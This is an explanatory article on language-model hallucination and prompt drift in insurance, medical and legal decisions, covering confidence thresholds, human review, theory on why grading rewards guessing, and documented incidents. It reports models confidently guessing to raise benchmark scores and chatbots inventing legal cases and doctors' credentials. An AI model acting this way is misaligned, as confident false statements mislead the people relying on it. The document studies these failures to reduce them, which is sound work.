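# Hallucination and Prompt Drift in High-Stakes Decisions: Confidence Thresholds and Human Review

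## How does a model's answer become a decision?

Hallucination and prompt drift are two faults of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the material the model received. Prompt drift is a change in what a system does with the same inputs after someone edits its instructions or the model behind it changes. People can lose money, treatment or legal rights when an organisation acts on an answer affected by either fault. A common safeguard is to attach a confidence score to each answer, use the answers that score above a threshold, and send the rest to a person for review.

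The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. They used it for tasks such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. The risk they named most often was hallucination.

### From claim to outcome

The running example is an invented home insurer that receives 1,000 claims a week and sorts them with a language model. One customer reports that a pipe burst overnight and ruined the kitchen floor. The case is the file on that claim: the form, a plumber's report, photographs, an invoice for €2,400 and the policy, which covers sudden bursts and excludes slow leaks.

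Software sends the model the file and a system prompt, a set of instructions that the insurer's staff wrote once for use in every case. Here the instructions require a verdict (pay or refuse), an amount, a reason and the document that supports the reason. The system prompt and the file together make up the prompt.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a language model as a probability distribution over text. In practice, the model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The Bank of Canada is expected to" and ends "interest rates", where the model might assign 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". These probabilities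 measure how likely each word is to come next, and a false sentence can consist entirely of likely words.

A model's name does not always identify the exact version in use. A name such as "GPT-5" denotes a product line, while a model version in the strict sense is one fixed snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents how a single name can point to different snapshots over time. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has used several versions behind that name. If the insurer's software calls such a name, it can get a different model on Tuesday from the one it got on Monday, even if the insurer's own code hasn't changed.

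The model's answer on the burst pipe claim is to refuse it, because the plumber's report describes a slow leak. The answer comes with a confidence score of 0.94, which is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is right. Such scores can come from token probabilities, repeated runs or the model's own stated estimate. The insurer's threshold is 0.90, so the refusal letter goes out without any employee reading the file. If the score had been 0.71, the file and the draft refusal would have joined a queue for a claims handler.

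The insurer is responsible for the outcome, whether it pays or refuses. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance to insurers in that state, requires that their decisions not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tools they use to make them.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a medical system with nearly the same parts. They ran 16 AI agents (models that work through a task in several steps, with tools) on 750 audits of patient records. One audit question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record, applies the clinical standard and returns a verdict with a stated confidence. If that confidence meets a threshold, the verdict is accepted. Otherwise, it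 goes to a clinician.

### What counts as a hallucination

The refusal above is a hallucination, because the plumber's report in the file records a joint that burst overnight. Hallucinations are plausible by definition, which makes them hard to spot. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a dictionary entry that also defines a hallucination as a "plausible but false or misleading response". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts, always in the form of a correct answer.

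Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the "slow leak" contradicts the plumber's report. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain. For example, the model might have written that this customer made a similar claim two years ago, when the file mentions no earlier claim. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a contradiction is often easier to detect because a checker can compare the answer with the source, while an addition may require outside knowledge. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that an addition can even be true. A true addition is still a fault for the insurer, because the customer cannot check or contest a refusal that rests on a fact from outside the file.

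*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, divides hallucinations differently. It uses "intrinsic" for output that conflicts with the input or isn't supported by it, and "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data. An insurer can read its own files but has no access to a provider's training data, so the older division, which compares output with the file, suits claims work better.

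Three other faults also produce wrong answers, and each calls for a different repair.

- A reasoning mistake starts from correct facts and goes wrong in a step between them. The model reads the €2,400 invoice and the customer's €500 excess correctly, then awards €2,100. The mistake can also hide behind a correct verdict: Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that rightly turns down a mortgage but cites an income-to-loan limit of 0.7 where the guideline sets 0.6.
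- An outdated fact was right when the model learned it. Bang and colleagues give the case of a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, after Paris has hosted the 2024 games. They classify this as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The insurer would meet the same fault if the model applied a legal deadline that parliament has since changed.
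- A copied error comes from the file. If the plumber wrote the wrong date and the model repeats it, the model has read the document correctly, and only a better document would help.

Taken literally, "false" in the definition also covers outdated facts and copied errors, and some researchers do use "hallucination" that broadly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a taxonomy that lists outdated knowledge and reasoning failures among the causes of hallucination. Even careful work doesn't clearly separate hallucination from faulty reasoning. Kalai and colleagues, for example, treat several models' miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination, though counting letters looks a good deal like reasoning. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition shapes what a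 benchmark measures. Hallucination rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable. These distinctions don't matter to the customer with the ruined floor, because a threshold acts on scores and lets through a wrong refusal with a high score, whatever its cause.

### Two meanings of prompt drift

Practitioners use "prompt drift" in two nearly opposite ways. In Agenta's *Prompt Drift* (2026), a guide from a vendor of prompt-management software, it means that the output changes even though the prompt stays the same, for instance because the provider has updated the model. The guide calls a deliberate edit that makes results worse "prompt regression". In Commey's *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), prompt drift means that developers' repeated edits to a prompt change behaviour they didn't mean to change. The online textbook chapter *LLM-Specific Monitoring & Drift Detection*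 also uses the term this way and calls the provider's changes "provider version drift".

Over six months, the insurer's staff might add a line to the prompt about roof claims after a hailstorm, a line about tone, and a line that asks for two quotes above €2,000. Each edit looks harmless, but together they could turn a payable pipe claim into a refusal. The verdict could also change because the provider replaces the model while the prompt stays the same. The customer cannot tell the two cases apart, and "prompt drift" here covers both. The two changes can also combine to cause a failure that neither would have caused alone. The textbook chapter describes developers who pile special-case instructions onto a prompt that they tuned for one model version. The provider then moves to a new version, which handles those instructions differently and sometimes returns malformed output.

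One changed answer is weak evidence of drift, because a model can give slightly different outputs to an identical prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens. Commey attributes this variation to hardware arithmetic and to the way servers batch requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. At those rates, 28 to 70 of the insurer's 1,000 weekly claims would get a different answer on an identical second run.

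The incoming cases can also change, even if the system handles any given claim as it did before. After a hailstorm, the insurer receives mostly roof claims, and a system that did well on pipes may do badly on roofs. Machine-learning researchers call this data drift. They call it concept drift when the right answer to the same claim changes, for example because the insurer starts to cover slow leaks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) explains both terms.

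The terms for these distinctions are inconsistent. Agenta counts shifts in the inputs as prompt drift. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance defines "model drift" as decay caused by differences between the training data and the data in use, whereas *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, uses the term for unannounced updates by the provider. An insurer and its regulator could therefore agree to monitor model drift but mean different things by it.

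An outside observer may not be able to tell which kind of change has occurred. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how chatbots' scores changed from day to day and listed possible causes, including model updates, changes in routing (which model a service passes a request to), and fresh news that the chatbots found through web search. The insurer can narrow down the cause more easily because it can save old claims and rerun them unchanged. If the verdicts on those claims change by more than ordinary variation, the new week's mix of claims cannot be the reason.

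### Two routes to a wrong decision

A threshold determines coverage, the share of cases that pass it and that the system handles automatically, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. If s is the confidence score and τ is the threshold, coverage is Pr(s ≥ τ) and selective risk is Pr(wrong | s ≥ τ). *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) gives equivalent definitions with an uncertainty score, where low values mean confidence. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces selective prediction to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer, which weighed the harm of an error against the harm of a rejection.

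In an ordinary week the invented insurer's 1,000 claims divide as follows.

| Route | Claims | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.90 or more: automatic | 800 | 780 | 20 |
| Score below 0.90: claims handler | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 920 | 80 |

Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%, compared with an error rate of 8% for all answers. Real systems can reach similar figures. In a test of a small open model on 1,218 prompts, *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.3% overall and 2.6% among the 80% most confident answers. The 243 least confident answers contained 64 of the 89 errors, and the most confident 35% contained none.

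How much human review a system needs depends on how well its confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, which overall accuracy does not measure. Chatrath and colleagues compared two systems that were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the clinical audits. To meet the same 76% reliability target, under the same assumption about the reviewers, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

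The burst-pipe refusal, which scored 0.94, is one of the 20 wrong answers that pass the threshold. The customer may appeal, but a wrong payment is less likely to be reported because the person who received it has little reason to complain.

If the score had been 0.71, the same refusal would have gone to a claims handler, along with a reason that cites the plumber's report. The handler would see the mistake by opening the report, but might trust the summary instead, perhaps because of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking). The handler would then confirm the refusal, leaving the customer no better off than if the letter had gone out automatically.

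Chatrath and colleagues put both routes into one formula for the reliability of the whole arrangement:

R = c · a + (1 − c) · a_h

Here c is coverage, a is the share of automatic decisions that are right, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Suppose the handlers correct 40 of the 60 wrong answers in their queue and leave the 140 right ones unchanged. Then a_h is 180 out of 200, or 0.9, and R = 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.96. The insurer makes 40 wrong decisions a week, 20 automatic and 20 reviewed. A higher threshold would send more claims to the handlers, which helps only if they get those additional claims right more often than the model does. Changing the threshold may also change a_h, because it changes the mix of easy and hard cases in the queue.

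Some insurers never let a model's answer become a decision automatically. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which has handled Australian claims for spoiled food under AUD 500 since July 2025. Seven AI agents check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount, but a person makes every payout decision. A wrong recommendation therefore takes effect only if that person accepts it, though they work from a summary written by one of the agents.

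## Why do language models state falsehoods confidently?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the distribution of text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to answer questions and follow instructions, largely by rewarding good responses. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining creates hallucinations for statistical reasons, and that post-training leaves many in place because developers grade answers in a way that rewards guessing.

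### How pretraining creates errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make false statements even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. To write only valid statements, a model must in effect rule out every invalid candidate, so writing is at least as hard as judging.

They call the judging task "Is-It-Valid". Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the test items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it assigns the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the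 two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that it misjudges.

The factor of 2 comes from adding two kinds of misjudgement. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of the model's output. Suppose the judge also rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. About 10% of a calibrated model's output then consists of rejected statements. Nearly all of that 10% is also false, because true statements are scarce and each rejected one has a tiny probability. About 20% of the model's output is therefore false, which is twice the judge's error rate of 10%, to which each half of the test contributes 5 points.

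The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid responses to wrong ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the term is about 0.5% and hardly weakens the bound.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Calibration is agreement between probabilities and results. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of it. The proof needs only a weak form of calibration, so δ is just the gap between the share of training text that lies above the 1/|E| cutoff and the share of the model's output that does. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because if the model put too little probability above the cutoff, multiplying all those probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss that training minimises.

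The proof does not depend on the model producing one word at a time. The theorem does allow for a program that never hallucinates, such as one that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. That program would be a very poor model of ordinary text, with a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that every language model must hallucinate, though a calibrated base model must if it faces questions it cannot learn to judge.

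### The birthday example

Some facts follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays, for example, doesn't help predict another person's. A model can learn such a fact only if it appears in the training text, and the number of these facts that appear there exactly once helps estimate how many don't appear at all.

Suppose the training text contains many statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once in the text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this 20% to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source would be about someone not yet seen. A calibrated base model produces birthday statements about unseen people at about the same rate as they occur in text. It has no information about these people's birthdays, so nearly every date it gives for them is wrong, and at least about 20% of its birthday statements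 are hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues call the 20% the singleton rate, sr. For N training statements, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a billion statements and a negligible δ, the corrections remove about one percentage point and leave a minimum error rate of 19%. With a million they remove about 12 points and leave only 8%, so the round figure of 20% holds for very large collections. The paper also shows that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, which means that the bound isn't far too pessimistic.

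Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in so many training documents. Facts about the home insurer's customers and plumbers appear in few, if any. If a customer's file omits the year their boiler was installed, the model's training data almost certainly doesn't include it either, but does include thousands of mentions of plausible years.

Models also make errors when a pattern exists but they cannot represent it. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It therefore cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and if the two sentences are equally common, at least half of its completions are wrong. The miscounted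 Ds in "DEEPSEEK" have a similar cause. Models process that word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly.

The insurer's verdict must be either pay or refuse. With one right and one wrong option, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the general bound becomes useless. For questions with C options and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt, where opt is the lowest error rate that any judge built from the same family of models could reach. With two options, this reduces to err ≥ opt. If no model of a given design can reliably distinguish a burst from a slow leak using a plumber's written description, further training of that design won't bring the error rate below opt.

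Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat, and prompts can differ from anything in the training text.

### Why post-training leaves the fault in place

Post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues liken this to a school exam on which a student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by making one up. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the average score, however small p is.

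Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions on a test that gives points only for correct answers. For the other 30, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. The guessing model scores 76 and the other scores 70, even though the guessing model made 24 false statements and the other made none. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that guesses. Scoring also favors specific answers over vague ones. "September 30" might get a point where "sometime in autumn" would not, even if the evidence supports only autumn.

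Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

They propose a different scoring rule and want the instructions for each question to state it. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the test demands. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

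p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula and would make answering worthwhile above two-thirds confidence.) For a model that is 60% confident, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering and zero for abstaining, so it should abstain. The same model should answer on a more lenient test with t below 0.6.

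| Confidence demanded (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT deducted marks for wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have used such penalties too. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty, because no single model can do best under every unstated penalty. They also want the penalty added to benchmarks that developers already use to rank their models, such as SWE-bench for software repairs, because a separate hallucination test can't outweigh many popular tests that reward guessing.

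An operator can create the same incentive in a prompt. The insurer's instructions require a verdict on every claim and don't include "the file does not say" as a possible answer.

### Training models to abstain

If the reward causes the guessing, a different reward should reduce it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on mathematics problems, where software can check the answers.

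Wu and colleagues' most direct method was to train the model with the proposed scoring rule itself. For each training problem, they drew a random t between 0 and 1, stated the rule in the prompt and rewarded the model by that rule. The method failed in preliminary experiments. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the refusal rate barely changed with the stated t. The model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. It hallucinated less as training went on, but the ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as t rose. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the constantly changing t, which they say made the training signal too noisy.

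They had more success when the model stated a confidence p with each answer and software compared p with t afterwards. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 1.2p − p² on average. It does best by stating p = 0.6, which earns 0.36, while claiming certainty earns only 0.20. Either overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward.

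Wu and colleagues tested models on BeyondAIME, a harder set of mathematics problems, and measured how much the option to abstain improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all values of t. The small trained model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale and GPT-5 gained 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, their ratios rose about 2.2-fold and 1.2-fold, respectively. When models flagged doubtful steps instead of withholding the whole answer, the gains were much smaller, at 0.183 for the trained model and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

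These figures compare each model with its own results when it answers everything, so they don't mean that the small model made fewer mistakes than GPT-5. The small model was also trained to do well on this kind of measure. Its result on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions it wasn't trained on, is better evidence that the skill carries over. Its stated confidence there matched its accuracy about as well as Grok 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, though it answered far fewer questions correctly. The experiment supports the claim that rewards shape guessing, but it also shows that writing a penalty into the instructions and training on it may not be enough. It provides little evidence about documents such as a claims file, where no program can check the answer.

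### What the argument assumes

The theorem applies to base models, but insurers buy models that have also been post-trained. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. When miscalibration (δ) is large, the bound no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. A post-trained model could in principle hallucinate much less than its base model, or more.

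The case against right-or-wrong grading has a different gap. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker under such grading, but not that training finds this strategy or that benchmark scores dominate a developer's decisions. A company that sells models to hospitals and insurers has commercial reasons to penalise false statements, however leaderboards score them. The small Qwen experiment provides some of the missing evidence, since changing the reward changed the model's behaviour, but nobody has published a comparison of a leading commercial model trained with and without the penalty.

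The framework also treats every response as right, wrong or "I don't know". A settlement that is €10 too low, a wrongful refusal and a long letter with a single false sentence each count as one error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some errors depend on context missing from the prompt, as when someone asks about "phones" but means landlines.

For the insurer, the most important assumption behind the birthday bound is that the model must recall the facts from training, because most of the facts of a claim are in the file. Many organisations also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so that the model can read an answer it would otherwise have to remember. Kalai and colleagues accept the evidence that search and retrieval reduce hallucinations, but they point out that right-or-wrong grading still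 rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful, and that search may not help a model that misreads or miscalculates what it already has. The burst-pipe refusal is an error of that last kind, because the plumber's report was in the prompt.

Search also depends on what the model has learned. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model needs to understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently, and that a model poorly aware of what it doesn't know may fail to search when it should. Estimates of how much error remains with search vary widely. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026), a Taiwanese opinion article, says retrieval reduces hallucinations by 30% to 70%, and cites a February 2026 study in which the best model still averaged a 30.2% hallucination rate with web search. The article doesn't name the study, so the 30.2% figure is weak evidence.

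Some newer tests do penalise false statements in work based on documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a legal benchmark with the legal software firm Harvey in which judges check each piece of work against its source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination scores zero for the task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This discourages needless embellishment. But work that misses any required point also scores zero, so a model that is unsure of a required fact cannot lower its score by guessing.

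### How often current models hallucinate

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that follows part of the advice about grading. Jackson and colleagues describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no documents or search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, per 100 questions, so an error loses one point, as in the proposed rule with t = 0.5.

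The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is

incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer to the remaining questions, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is the rate multiplied by the number of those 100 questions that the model did not answer correctly.

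The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with older ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting is the most accurate model, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference between these figures means that the model answered about 12 of every 100 questions incorrectly. It failed to get 21 of every 100 right, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%.

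Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. A model can get a low rate by refusing nearly every question, but *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon has the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. That leaves at most 55 of every 100 questions that Carbon doesn't answer correctly, and it gives wrong answers to 4.2% of those, or at most about 2.3 questions.

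The table converts the published rates for several models. The figures for the original test come from Jackson and colleagues for the 2025 models and from Artificial Analysis (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% | 39 |
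| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | at least 45% | 4% | at most 2.3 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 gave the same number of wrong answers, though Fable's hallucination rate was more than twice as high. Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Fable had far fewer such questions and guessed at most of them.

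A newer model can also guess more than the one it replaces. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5 and about 1.8 more wrong ones, which left the net score unchanged. The Decoder reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. An insurer that upgrades to a more accurate model may therefore get confident errors in cases where the old model would have declined to answer.

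These rates show that the best model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With one point deducted per wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score. If nine points were deducted, as at t = 0.9, and the models gave the same answers, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24. The rates don't predict how often a model will misjudge a claim, because the questions are deliberately hard and the models have no file to read.

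## How have false answers led to bad decisions?

A false answer can cause harm in two ways. Someone may act on it and make a bad decision, as the insurer did with the burst pipe. Or someone may discover the error, which leads to consequences such as a fine or a withdrawn document. Most documented incidents are of the second kind, because an error usually enters the public record only after someone has caught it.

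### When someone acted on the answer

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman asked a trial court in the US state of Georgia to reopen her divorce. The judge refused in an order that her husband's lawyer appears to have drafted, and that relied on two cases that do not exist. The judge could have caught the error by looking up the cases before signing. The woman pointed it out on appeal, and the state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court inferred from the kind of errors in the legal papers that an AI system had written them, but it had no proof. The trial judge might have made the same decision based on real cases.

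An Air Canada passenger relied on a false answer from the airline's chatbot, which told him he could apply for a discount after his flight. The airline actually required passengers to apply for and receive the discount before travelling. A Canadian tribunal held the airline to the chatbot's answer in 2024, GZERO Media reports. No employee read the answer before the passenger did, so the only remaining check was for him to compare it with the airline's written policy. Customers have little reason to compare one part of a company's website with another.

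In both cases the person who lost out had a reason to dispute the false statement and somewhere to take the dispute.

### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known incident is still *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal judge in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research in an injury claim against an airline, believed its answers, and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors, the lawyers stood by the citations when the other side and the judge questioned them. They also submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

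A firm can have rules and training and still file a brief that nobody has checked against the cited decisions. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 of its staff. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee nevertheless filed quotations that did not exist. When told so, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court did not penalize the firm but ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. Because the cited cases were real, someone had to read them to find the errors; searching for their names would not have been enough. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had also filed a faulty correction, which contained more fake cases.

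People can also get a hallucinated answer without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which said the newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Trying to look up the judgment would have exposed the error. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

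A false citation doesn't always change the result of a case. Damien Charlotin, the researcher who runs the database, told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. False citations can also harm clients in other ways. In a Massachusetts dispute over insurance coverage, a federal judge found inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings and barred the plaintiffs' California lawyer from representing them. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the lawyer must also pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

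### False statements from governments and companies

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in 2026 after the discovery of AI-generated references that nobody could verify. *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* (Malinga, 2026) reports the withdrawal as one of several such incidents, some of them at major international consulting firms. The policy's drafters evidently did not look up every reference before publication. The false references may not have influenced any of the proposals. The incident caused embarrassment and delay, but the draft was withdrawn before it became policy, and there is no sign that it led to a bad rule.

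New York City's chatbot for residents recommended actions that would have broken city and federal law, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*. Anyone who followed the advice could have been fined, though the law firm doesn't name anyone who did.

The best-documented medical case concerns doctors' qualifications rather than a diagnosis. Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and took bookings. In April 2025 the chatbot answered that the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed any specialist training. Two further answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. All three ended with an offer to book an appointment.

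The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and has published the judgment. In the case, Aesthetify said that it had trained the chatbot only on its own website texts and frequently asked questions. Both sides agreed that this material contained no false statement about the two doctors who own the company. The website advertised some of the company's other doctors as specialists, so the model may have transferred their titles to the owners, but the court did not establish the cause. In any case, training the chatbot on accurate documents did not stop it from adding a claim that was not in them.

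Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the association complained. It then changed the prompt to tell the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (specialist), and added a filter that removes the word from answers. The filter presumably also hides the specialist titles that other doctors at the company hold, because it cannot distinguish a true title from a false one.

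Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, damaged a Munich publisher that had never used them. In January 2026, people who searched for the publisher together with the German word for "scam" read that it was known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. Google's search box suggested adding the word. According to the regional court's judgment (LG München I, 2026), the overview connected the publisher with other companies, though none of the linked pages did. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

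Readers could have discovered this by opening the link, but the overview read like a complete answer. The publisher complained on 2 February and found a similar text on 10 February. Google replied on 24 February, asking for more information. The court didn't say in its judgment how many customers the publisher lost, if any.

### Who is responsible for a false statement?

Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, that nobody could have foreseen the answers, and that consumers know chatbots make mistakes. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all four arguments. It reasoned that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on it, as the company showed by quickly repairing it. The court treated the outside firm's failings as the company's own. It reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery were obviously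 going to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It saw no evidence that consumers distrust chatbots and thought that many trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

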